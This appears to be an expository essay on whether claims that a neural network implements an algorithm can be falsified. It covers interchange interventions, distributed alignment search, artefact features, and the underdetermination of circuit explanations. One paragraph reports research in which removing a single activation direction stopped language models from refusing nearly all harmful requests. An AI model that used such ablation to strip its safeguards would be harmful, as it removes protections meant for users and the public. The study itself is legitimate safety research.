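# Can a claim that a neural network implements an algorithm be falsified, and what must be shown before a feature is called spurious?

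## What does it mean to say that a network implements an algorithm?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts to produce the right outputs. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows to get from an input to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by examining and altering the network's internals. Researchers in this field often claim that a particular network runs a particular algorithm, for instance that it adds two numbers by turning each into a rotation and combining the rotations.

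Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore hold, in *Causal Abstraction*, that claims about a network's structure can meet the highest standard of falsification by experiment. Whether a given claim meets that standard depends first on what it asserts.

### Function, algorithm and location

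Two programs can compute the same function by different algorithms. For example, one program might sort a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while another splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both produce the same output for every input. Either program could also store its intermediate results elsewhere in memory without changing its algorithm.

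The same distinctions apply to networks. The input-output function is what a network computes, and we can observe it by running the network on inputs. The algorithm is how the network computes that function, meaning which intermediate quantities it works out and how it combines them. The components, such as particular layers or units, are where it computes and holds those quantities. An algorithm claim is the claim that a network computes its answers through the intermediate steps of a stated algorithm, and does not merely give the same outputs.

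This division resembles one that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982 between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. Geiger and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability at Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. Researchers can read a network's weights directly at the bottom level, but a list of billions of weights explains very little to a person. They can also test which problem the network solves. At the middle level, they have to propose a procedure and then check whether the network uses it.

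Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to implement an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) answers that the parts of the system must causally affect one another in the way that the steps of the algorithm do. Much of the experimental work on networks uses the same idea. Researchers using the strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) labels "what-then-where" first write down a candidate algorithm, then search the network for places that could hold its variables. A result from this strategy is always a joint claim that the network implements the algorithm and that it holds the variables in particular places.

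### What there is to look at

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation or internal state. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, computes one such vector for every layer and every position in the text. A feature is a direction, a subspace or a single unit in that state that is said to carry one concept or variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Features often don't correspond to single units. Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one unit usually helps encode several properties, and one property is spread over many units. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour.

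Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. This shows only that the activations contain the information, and later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word, but the pond still would not represent it.

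To learn what a network uses, one has to change something and observe the output. The oldest way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. If performance collapses, the component mattered, but ablation doesn't show what the component represented. For example, if removing four units ruins a network's ability to tell whether two objects match, the units may have represented the verdict or the identity of one of the objects. The damage could look much the same in either case.

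### Copying part of one run into another

An interchange intervention gives a more specific test. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records an internal state. Then the experimenter runs it on a base input and, partway through, replaces part or all of the state with its value from the source run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If the state has $d$ units and the experimenter copies only unit $i$, the altered state is

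$$h^{s\to b} = (h^b_1, \dots, h^s_i, \dots, h^b_d),$$

where $b$ marks the base run and $s$ the source run. Many papers call the procedure activation patching. Copying the entire state at a site is whole-state patching.

Millière and Buckner illustrate this with capitals. The source prompt is "The capital of France is" and the base prompt is "The capital of Germany is". After a component is copied from the source run into the base run, the network answers "Paris". The copied component evidently affects the answer. But it might carry the country, the city, or just an instruction to print "Paris", because copying any of these would produce the same answer.

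A task from research on relational reasoning allows a sharper test. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) writes it as

$$T(x) = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big).$$

The obvious algorithm for this "hierarchical equality" task computes two intermediate variables, whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and then compares them.

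Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B). The left and right equalities are both true, so they match and the answer is true. Suppose the source input is (A, C, D, E). Both equalities are false, so they match again and the answer is also true. If we copy only the value of the left equality from the source into the base, left becomes false and right stays true, so the algorithm's answer is false, which neither input produces by itself.

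If a network runs this algorithm, and the experimenter has found the part of its state that holds the left equality, then copying that part must flip the output to false. A part that holds the final answer cannot do this, since it would replace one "true" with another. Nor can whole-state patching, which at a layer through which everything passes simply reproduces the source run. A second source, (C, C, D, E), whose own answer is false, tests the reverse: here the left equality is true in both runs, so copying it should change nothing. With (A, A, B, B) as the base throughout, the predictions are:

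| Source input | Source's own answer | If the copied part holds the left equality | If it holds the final answer | If it holds the identity of the first object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A, C, D, E) | true | false | true | true |
| (C, C, D, E) | false | true | false | false |

In both rows, the left-equality hypothesis predicts the opposite of what its rivals predict. Pairs like the Paris prompt can't distinguish the hypotheses this way, because copying the source's answer is enough to pass. The preprint *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses only pairs of this kind, where the expected answer after the copy is always the source's own. These pairs suit its purpose, which is to measure how strongly a site affects the output, but they provide less evidence about which intermediate variable the site holds.

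When a task has only two possible answers, one flipped answer is weak evidence, because a clumsy intervention might break the computation and yield "false" by accident. Experimenters therefore use many pairs of inputs, some that should flip the answer and some that should not. Tasks with more possible outputs also help. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) works through an example in which the algorithm sums three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The base (4, 2, 8) gives 14, and the source (3, 8, 7) gives 18. Replacing the base's partial sum, 6, with the source's, 11, should give 11 + 8 = 19, which a broken network is unlikely to produce by chance.

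### Causal abstraction and how researchers score it

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm's variables and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Write $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{A}$ for the algorithm, and $\tau$ for the rule that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is that

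$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some part $I$ of the network to a value $i$ and has a counterpart in the algorithm. On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result. On the right, one translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

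None of this means anything until someone says which part of the network corresponds to which variable. The alignment map does that. For hierarchical equality it re-expresses a state $h$ in new coordinates and assigns them to the variables,

$$\phi(h) = (z_{\text{left}},\, z_{\text{right}},\, z_{\text{rest}}),$$

where the last block collects whatever the algorithm leaves out. In the simplest case $\phi$ just sorts the units into groups. It can also rotate the state, or bend it in more complicated ways, and how much bending to allow is a contested choice, because with completely unrestricted maps any network matches any algorithm.

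The experimenter does not need to know in advance which numbers encode "left is false". Running the network on an input whose left pair differs produces those numbers, and the interchange intervention copies them into the original run.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand, so its correspondence to the algorithm is fully known. Each input has four objects, and each object is one of three shapes. Four units in the first hidden layer represent the left equality, and the other four represent the right. There are 81 possible inputs and therefore 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source. Their code tests every pairing, and the network and the algorithm agree whichever equality is copied. They also agree when the two equalities are copied from two different sources.

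Trained networks seldom match an algorithm that perfectly, so researchers report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{\mathcal{N}}^{\,s\to b} = y_{\mathcal{A}}^{\,s\to b}\,\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of base-source pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task, which compares outputs without intervening.

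### Searching for the part to copy

In a trained network nobody knows beforehand where the left equality is, or whether any group of units holds it. A tiny network for logical AND, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use as their running example, shows how looking at single units can go wrong. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden units:

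$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

It outputs true when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), so its behaviour is perfect.

The candidate algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. Suppose $h_1$ is the variable for the first input. Copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should then make the answer true. The copy sets $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is below the threshold, so the answer is false, and the claim that the network implements this algorithm fails under that alignment.

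However, the alignment is at fault. The hidden state is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, copy the first coordinate, and rotate it forward again, the sum is 1.88. The answer is now true, as the algorithm predicts, and the same rotation works for every other swap.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in that paper, finds such rotations automatically. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions to give each variable. For each base-source pair, the method rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with what the algorithm predicts for that swap, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to shrink the mismatch. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. For one variable, the swap amounts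 to

$$h^{s\to b} = h^b + PP^{\top}(h^s - h^b),$$

where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the learned subspace. The formula takes the difference between the two states, keeps only the component inside the subspace, and adds it to the base.

On hierarchical equality, the search method made a large difference. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, including on objects absent from its training data. When they aligned both equalities with groups of neighbouring units in the first layer, the best IIA across many groupings was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. DAS reached 1.00 in the same layer. An alternative algorithm, which stores only the first object's identity and does all the comparisons in the last step, also solves the task, but its best IIA under DAS in that layer was 0.52. The DAS scores are somewhat inflated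 because they come from the same data that trained the rotation and each is the best of three runs, but the gap between the two algorithms is still hard to attribute to chance.

The IIA for the two equalities also depended on depth, dropping to about 0.50 by the third layer. The network had probably merged the two results into an answer by then, so there was no separate left equality to copy. The same algorithm claim can therefore hold at one layer and fail at another, so a report of IIA has to name the site.

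Researchers still routinely use DAS. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how language models track which pronoun belongs to whom, and takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesized algorithm. This inference is common in the field, but it is also the most disputed.

### Two things people mean by "spurious"

Critics of an interpretability result often call the feature it reports spurious. The word covers two quite different complaints.

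An artefact feature is one whose reported meaning or effect comes from the method of analysis, not from the network's ordinary computation. The preprint *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in a thought experiment. It starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, then adds one neuron that records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) and has no outgoing connections. Nothing later in the network can depend on this neuron, so the outputs don't change.

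Suppose the analyst now copies along a diagonal, a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the direction that sets the verb's number. The number coordinate is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. The base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter", both singular, so the two states differ only in gender, by 2. Copying along the diagonal splits that difference equally, adding 1 to the gender coordinate and 1 to the number coordinate. Number goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the network continues with "are". It looks as though the network picks its verbs by the subject's gender, although by construction it does not.

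Sutter and colleagues describe a feature as having an input side and an output side. The input side determines the feature's value for each input, and the output side determines how that value affects the answer. Here the diagonal's input side comes from one direction and its output side from another, and the intervention itself links them.

A shortcut cue is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data without determining it. The network may really use it. Millière and Buckner note that networks are notorious for learning shallow heuristics when those are enough to score well. For example, suppose the noun closest to the verb has the same number as the subject in nearly all the training sentences. A network could learn to go by the closest noun, do well on similar sentences, and then produce "The keys next to the counter is". Changing the network's record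 of the closest noun's number would change the verb, which would correctly show that the network uses this cue to choose verbs.

In the gender case, the analyst made a mistake and the network doesn't need fixing. In the closest-noun case, the analyst is right about the network, which has learned the wrong rule.

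## Do outputs, or even interventions, single out one algorithm?

Sometimes the evidence fits several incompatible explanations of how a network computes its answers equally well. This is called underdetermination, and it can arise whether researchers only observe the network's outputs or also intervene on its internals. Anyone who calls a feature an artefact assumes that the evidence can show which explanation is correct.

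Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone do not single out one algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of ten whole numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains every number exactly once. One method is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, ..., 10. Another is to look for duplicates, since a list of ten such numbers without duplicates must contain all of them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort and two that count, and hand-coded each one as a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm. All 600 networks score at least 96%, so a high score does not distinguish the networks that sort from those that count.

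### When more tests would help

Underdetermination can be temporary or permanent. It is temporary if the test results so far fit two explanations, but more tests of the same kind would separate them. For example, a sorting network and a counting network might agree on the first thousand lists and disagree on the next one. Underdetermination is permanent for a given kind of test if no number of such tests would separate the explanations. For example, input-output tests can't separate two networks that give the same output for every possible input, though a different kind of test may do so immediately.

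He, Wu and colleagues constructed such a pair in the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026). The first system is a recurrent network of four units, which feed back into one another at every time step. At each update, a unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. The second system is a feed-forward chain of four units, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it. Noise sometimes makes units in both systems take the wrong value. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain.

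To see why these give the same results, write $s_i = +1$ if unit $i$ starts off and $s_i = -1$ if it starts on. Computing "an odd number are on" then amounts to multiplying. Leaving out the noise, units 2, 3 and 4 of the recurrent network after one update are

$$s_1 s_3 s_4, \qquad s_1 s_2 s_4, \qquad s_1 s_2 s_3.$$

At the second update, unit 1 takes the product of these three:

$$s_1^3\, s_2^2\, s_3^2\, s_4^2 = s_1,$$

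because every square equals 1. Unit 1 has returned to its starting value, whatever the other units were doing. The chain also delivers the starting value of unit 1 to its output after two updates, by plain copying. He and colleagues set the noise levels so that the errors match too. In both systems the output equals the input with probability 0.578.

No number of input-output trials at this delay can separate the two systems. But if the experimenter also records one unit inside the system, about 17 trials on average give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

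The tie also breaks if the experimenter reads the output after one update or three. But choosing a different delay would not let behaviour settle the matter, because He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network of this type and any delay, some feed-forward network matches it at that delay. The construction makes a copy of all the units for every time step, and each copy feeds the next.

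Partial access to the internals can also leave hypotheses that no amount of further recording can tell apart. Suppose the experimenter never records or sets two of the units in a similar five-unit network. Each of these hidden units has a fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how reliably it computes its value. The two fidelities affect recordings of the other three units only through their product, so fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the hidden units removes this ambiguity.

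### The price of ruling out the alternatives

He and colleagues also calculate how many trials a claim requires. For any claim about a mechanism, there is a set of possible mechanisms that would make it false. Each trial provides some evidence against each of them, and the claim is only as secure as the evidence against the one that is hardest to rule out. The information distance $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against that mechanism, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available interventions in the best way:

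$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta' \in \overline{\mathcal{H}}}\; \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, $\overline{\mathcal{H}}$ contains the mechanisms that falsify the claim (and their limits), and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use intervention $a$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the true mechanism than under the rival.

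If $D^*$ is zero, then some falsifying mechanism produces the same data as the true one, or comes arbitrarily close. A procedure that limits its rate of false assertions to $\alpha$ will then assert the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, even though the claim may be true and however many trials it gets. This is permanent underdetermination. If $D^*$ is positive, the underdetermination is temporary. A procedure with the same error limit that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

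$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the numerator is about 3, so a distance of 0.1 means at least 30 trials and a distance of 0.001 means at least 3,000. He and colleagues also give a procedure whose cost approaches this bound as $\alpha$ shrinks.

The calculation depends on which mechanisms the researcher counts as possible. If the researcher overlooks a rival, the calculation does not account for it and the certificate does not rule it out. One can write down every possible mechanism for a network of four binary units, but nobody can list all the algorithms that a language model might be running. For algorithm claims about large models, $D^*$ is therefore more useful for understanding what a test must do than for deciding how many trials to run.

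### Every explanation of a tiny network

Looking inside the recurrent network and the chain was enough to tell them apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested whether the standard criteria for circuits and interchange interventions always leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. An explanation is identifiable under stated criteria if it is the only one that fits them.

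Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. They then asked which simpler logic gates the network uses and where it computes them. They compared only explanations with the same aim and level of detail, so that coarse and fine descriptions of the same computation wouldn't count as rivals.

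They first tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each one, they then looked for every way to interpret its units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Next they started from two candidate algorithms, each of which builds XOR from simpler gates. They tried every assignment of the intermediate gates to groups of units and kept those with an interchange intervention accuracy of exactly 1. After they discarded redundant versions, 159 mappings remained, some for each algorithm. So perfect accuracy did not determine which algorithm the network runs or where in the network it runs.

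Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single circuit in another XOR network. The circuit's first-layer units take different values when none, one or both of the inputs are on. One unit's value is highest with both inputs off and lowest with both on. Reading this unit as a logic gate requires choosing a cutoff and treating every value above it as "on". With the cutoff at −0.003, the unit is on unless both inputs are on, which makes it a NAND gate. With the cutoff at 0.321, it is on only if both inputs are off, which makes it a NOR gate. Half of the 24 readings use the first cutoff and half the second, with the neighbouring unit taking the opposite role each time.

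Another test would rule out some of these readings. For example, two of them agree about every unit except the output. Call the two second-layer units $p$ and $q$. One reading has the output compute "not $p$", and the other has it compute "$q$ and not $p$". These gates give different results only when $p$ and $q are both off, which none of the four possible inputs causes. But an experimenter could copy $p$ from a run in which it is off and $q$ from another run in which it is off. The first reading then predicts true and the second predicts false. Interventions like this can resolve this sort of underdetermination. The count of 45,500 readings includes an unknown amount of it, because the readings only had to match activations that occur naturally.

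The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed every interchange intervention on a single variable. Intervening on several variables at once might eliminate some of them. But this search considered only groups of units. Allowing the variables to lie along arbitrary directions or curved surfaces adds many more candidates, and if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm fits.

### An ambiguity that interventions remove

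*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a minimal example in which more interventions do resolve the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is a position paper that urges researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Its example is a system with one input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes that both copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

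Suppose we test possible circuits by setting everything outside the circuit to 0. The circuit that contains only $A$ passes, since $A$ alone reproduces the output. So does the circuit that contains only $B$, and so does the one with both. To choose between them, we can feed in $X = 0$ and force one node to 1:

| Claimed circuit | Correct output with the rest set to 0? | Prediction for $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | Prediction for $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
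| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $A$ only | yes | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | yes | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | yes | 1 | 1 |

The actual system outputs 1 in both cases, so only the circuit with both nodes fits. Researchers often break ties by preferring the smallest circuit, but that rule would have eliminated the one that fits. It also gives no way to choose between the other two, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the system unchanged.

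This kind of redundancy, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, is called overdetermination. It may be common in trained networks, where removing one component often has little effect because others take over. We know exactly which interventions will expose it in the two-node system, but in a large network the backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions for such networks as an open problem.

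### Do the numbers carry over to large networks?

Méloux and colleagues repeated their searches on many small networks, each trained on a single logic gate, and varied the width of the two hidden layers from two units to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose with width from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. They skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable, so the true number of readings is higher.

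Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. They trained networks with three units in each hidden layer to compute between one and six gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. This may be because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity for redundant pathways.

These trends have opposite effects for language models, which are very large but also perform a very large number of tasks. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. But they gave those layers only three units each so that they could enumerate the circuits, so this result is also about a very small system, though one that is part of a larger network.

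They reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why it would. This seems right, because their networks are clear counterexamples to the idea that the usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation. But these counterexamples don't show how often the guarantee fails, and the counts from their networks are little evidence of how many algorithms fit a given behaviour of a given language model.

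### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Larger trained networks provide some evidence about how much a network's mechanism can vary while its behaviour stays the same. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

They then ran interchange interventions, copying some hidden units from a source sequence into a base sequence and letting the network read a few more digits. If the copied units carry the running parity, the final answer should follow the source. They looked for the smallest set of units that made the answer follow the source more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

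They did the same with language models. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The source sentence repeats Mary instead of John, so its answer is John. In GPT-2 small, three heads must be copied to transfer the answer more than 90% of the time. Two heads are enough in five models that have the same architecture and differ from one another only in the random seed used in training. At a 95% threshold, two of those five models also require a third head.

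GPT-2 small differs greatly from the other models, since its best pair of heads succeeds only 47% of the time, compared with at least 90% for theirs. The five models that differ by seed are more alike. They split into two sizes at the 95% threshold because their best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, and the threshold happens to fall within that range. Each of these pairs also has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10.

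A difference in the number of heads doesn't imply a difference in algorithm either. One network might spread a variable over three heads while another keeps the same variable in two. Sun and Toneva cite work by Tigges and colleagues on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, in which larger models need more components for this sentence task even though the underlying interpretation stays the same. The results of He and colleagues establish that accuracy doesn't determine how a network distributes its computation over its parts. Modular addition provides better evidence that trained networks can differ in the algorithm itself, because researchers have described rival algorithms in networks that perform this same task.

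### What 220 certified claims say

He and colleagues then tested claims about seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They added two tasks to the sentence task, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions, and tested 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they searched for small sets of heads that transfer the answer and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot. Before running the final test, they wrote down claims such as "some set of at most $k$ heads transfers the answer more than 90% of the time", with thresholds from 50% to 98%, and predicted how many interventions it would take to establish each one.

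They registered 224 claims in this way, tested 223 and certified 220, with a 5% error limit for each. The cost fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The best sets there succeeded between 98.0% and 98.1% of the time, which was too close to the threshold for 200,000 interventions to show that they met it.

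The number of interventions needed to certify that a success rate is above a threshold grows as the inverse square of its distance from that threshold. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time, and it took a median of about 94,000 interventions to certify that this is above 90%. For one of the models trained with a different seed, whose best pair of heads succeeds 97.5% of the time, it took 391.

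The usual practice of making a simple estimate from a batch of prompts can easily get such close cases wrong. He and colleagues tested it on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The estimate supported the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificates supported none of the false claims in 3,600 tests.

He and colleagues registered a claim only if its best set of heads had already passed the threshold in the pilot. Their result of 220 out of 223 shows that they can establish this type of claim with a known error rate and predict the resources needed, but because of that selection, it doesn't measure how often bold hypotheses about language models survive.

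The claims are also much weaker than algorithm claims. Each is that *some* small set of heads is sufficient, so one example proves it, even if other sets would also work. He and colleagues certified 118 further claims that no set of a given smaller size is sufficient. In 6 of the 16 combinations, these established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set, but that size doesn't identify the algorithm.

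These tests don't establish what information the heads carry. In all of them, the intervention succeeds if the model gives the source's answer, as when "Paris" is copied into a prompt about Germany. On the sentence task, the certificate would be the same whether the heads carry the name to print, the name to avoid, or the position of the repeated name. Identifying the algorithm would require interventions like those for hierarchical equality, where the candidate algorithms predict different answers.

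### Does there have to be one right answer?

Suppose that, after all the available tests, several explanations of a network still fit. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem.

Realists hold that a trained network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability research should find it. A lot of the field's language fits this view, and Méloux and colleagues collect examples of researchers describing the discovery of "the circuit" for a task. A realist would conclude from the 159 perfect mappings that the tests were too weak.

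The best reason to be a realist is that explanations which agree on everything tested so far can predict different behavior in untested cases, so it matters which one is true. In the XOR example, two readings of the output unit agreed on all natural inputs and gave opposite predictions when both units feeding it were off. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, a realist who claims to have recovered the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability is a precondition for the realist's claim rather than an alternative to it.

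Pragmatists hold that an explanation is a simplified model that someone builds for a purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. They consider two explanations equally good if both serve the purpose equally well, and they see no problem with having both.

The case for pragmatism is easiest to see with a result that is useful without any algorithm. He and colleagues studied how language models refuse harmful requests. For each of five models, they found a direction in the internal state by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and then removed it from the model's states throughout the computation. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests, and afterwards they refused at most 1.4%. Between 120 and 200 test requests per model were enough to certify that removing some such direction stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful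 requests. Somebody who wants to know how fragile these refusals are has an answer, and it would stay the same under any account of how the model recognizes harm. (The test counts an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so it measures whether the model declines, and not how harmful the answer is.)

A pragmatist can also argue that the question "what is the one true explanation?" is incomplete until someone specifies which behaviour to explain, which interventions the explanation should predict, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, but adds that once someone has made these choices, there are objective facts about which explanations fit best. Pragmatism therefore doesn't make every explanation acceptable, and pragmatists still need controls, since a method can produce a useful-looking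 result by chance or because of how it works.

There is a third possibility, which is that some of the rivals are the same explanation in different words. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention them as a case in which science lives with both. Something similar happens in their XOR networks. One of the formulas that fits perfectly in one network is

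$$\neg\big((a \wedge b) \vee \neg(a \vee b)\big),$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". By a standard rule of logic, this is the same as

$$\neg(a \wedge b) \wedge (a \vee b).$$

Each first computes whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is. They differ only in how they arrange the negations when combining the two results. A realist seems to lose nothing by treating them as one algorithm. But no such rewriting turns sorting a list into checking it for duplicates, because the intermediate quantities are different.

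We therefore need a criterion for when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this by making variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm. They then check whether one network's internal states are as similar to those of the other network's variants as to those of its own variants. The comparison ignores linear changes of coordinates.

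On the permutation task, this procedure distinguished the six hand-coded algorithms. The four sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the two counting algorithms, where 1 means the procedure can't distinguish them. On the sentence task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within their families and 0.13 across them, which agrees with earlier circuit analyses. The differences between the hand-coded algorithms couldn't be seen in the outputs of the 600 networks that implemented them, so internal evidence can at least show that two networks work differently, even when no one has said what either does.

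For a trained network, however, researchers make the variants by altering components outside a circuit they have already identified. If the circuit is wrong or incomplete, some variants may not preserve the algorithm. A high score also doesn't show which algorithm the networks share. Two sorting networks would match each other even if everyone believed that both were counting.

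## What result would refute an algorithm claim?

In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations, because otherwise no result could test it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this to neural networks by requiring every explanation of a network to make testable predictions. The claim that a network solves hierarchical equality by first working out whether each pair matches seems to meet this requirement, because it predicts what happens when an experimenter copies the value for whether the left pair matches from one run into another, and that prediction can fail.

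The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. In the tiny network for logical AND, for example, the swap failed only because no single unit held the first input, and rotating the alignment fixed it.

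Testing an algorithm claim requires what philosophers call auxiliary assumptions about where the variables are, which alignment map translates them, which inputs the claim covers, which interventions are fair tests, and how much error to tolerate.

### One claim in two forms

Here is a claim about a network trained on hierarchical equality, with all five assumptions fixed:

> The subspace $S$ of the first hidden layer holds the left equality. When we run the network on two inputs of four random objects each and copy the value of $S$ from one run into the other, the output matches the algorithm's prediction at least 95% of the time.

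Here is the same claim with the assumptions left open:

> Somewhere in the network, under some alignment map, there is a variable for the left equality, and the network uses it to compute its answer.

Suppose a test goes badly. The table shows what a defender of the open claim could reply.

| Assumption | Fixed claim | Reply available to a defender of the open claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | first hidden layer | The variable is in another layer. |
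| Alignment map | the subspace $S$ | The variable lies along other directions, or on a curved surface. |
| Input domain | four random objects | The network uses this algorithm only on other inputs. |
| Permitted interventions | copying $S$ between two ordinary runs | The copy put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. |
| Tolerance | at least 95% agreement | The fit is close enough. |

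The fixed claim rules out any accuracy below 95% on such pairs. It would be false if copying $S$ from sources like (A, C, D, E) into (A, A, B, B) left the answer at "true" half the time. Its defender could propose another layer or subspace, but that would be a new claim. Geiger and colleagues refuted fixed claims in this way when none of the groups of neighbouring units they tried held the two equalities. The open claim survived, and DAS then found a rotation of the same layer that fitted.

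Write $\mathrm{IIA}(\ell, \phi)$ for the accuracy at site $\ell$ under map $\phi$. Even if we fix the inputs, the interventions and the tolerance, the open claim asserts only that

$$\exists \ell\, \exists \phi:\ \mathrm{IIA}(\ell,\phi) \ge 0.95.$$

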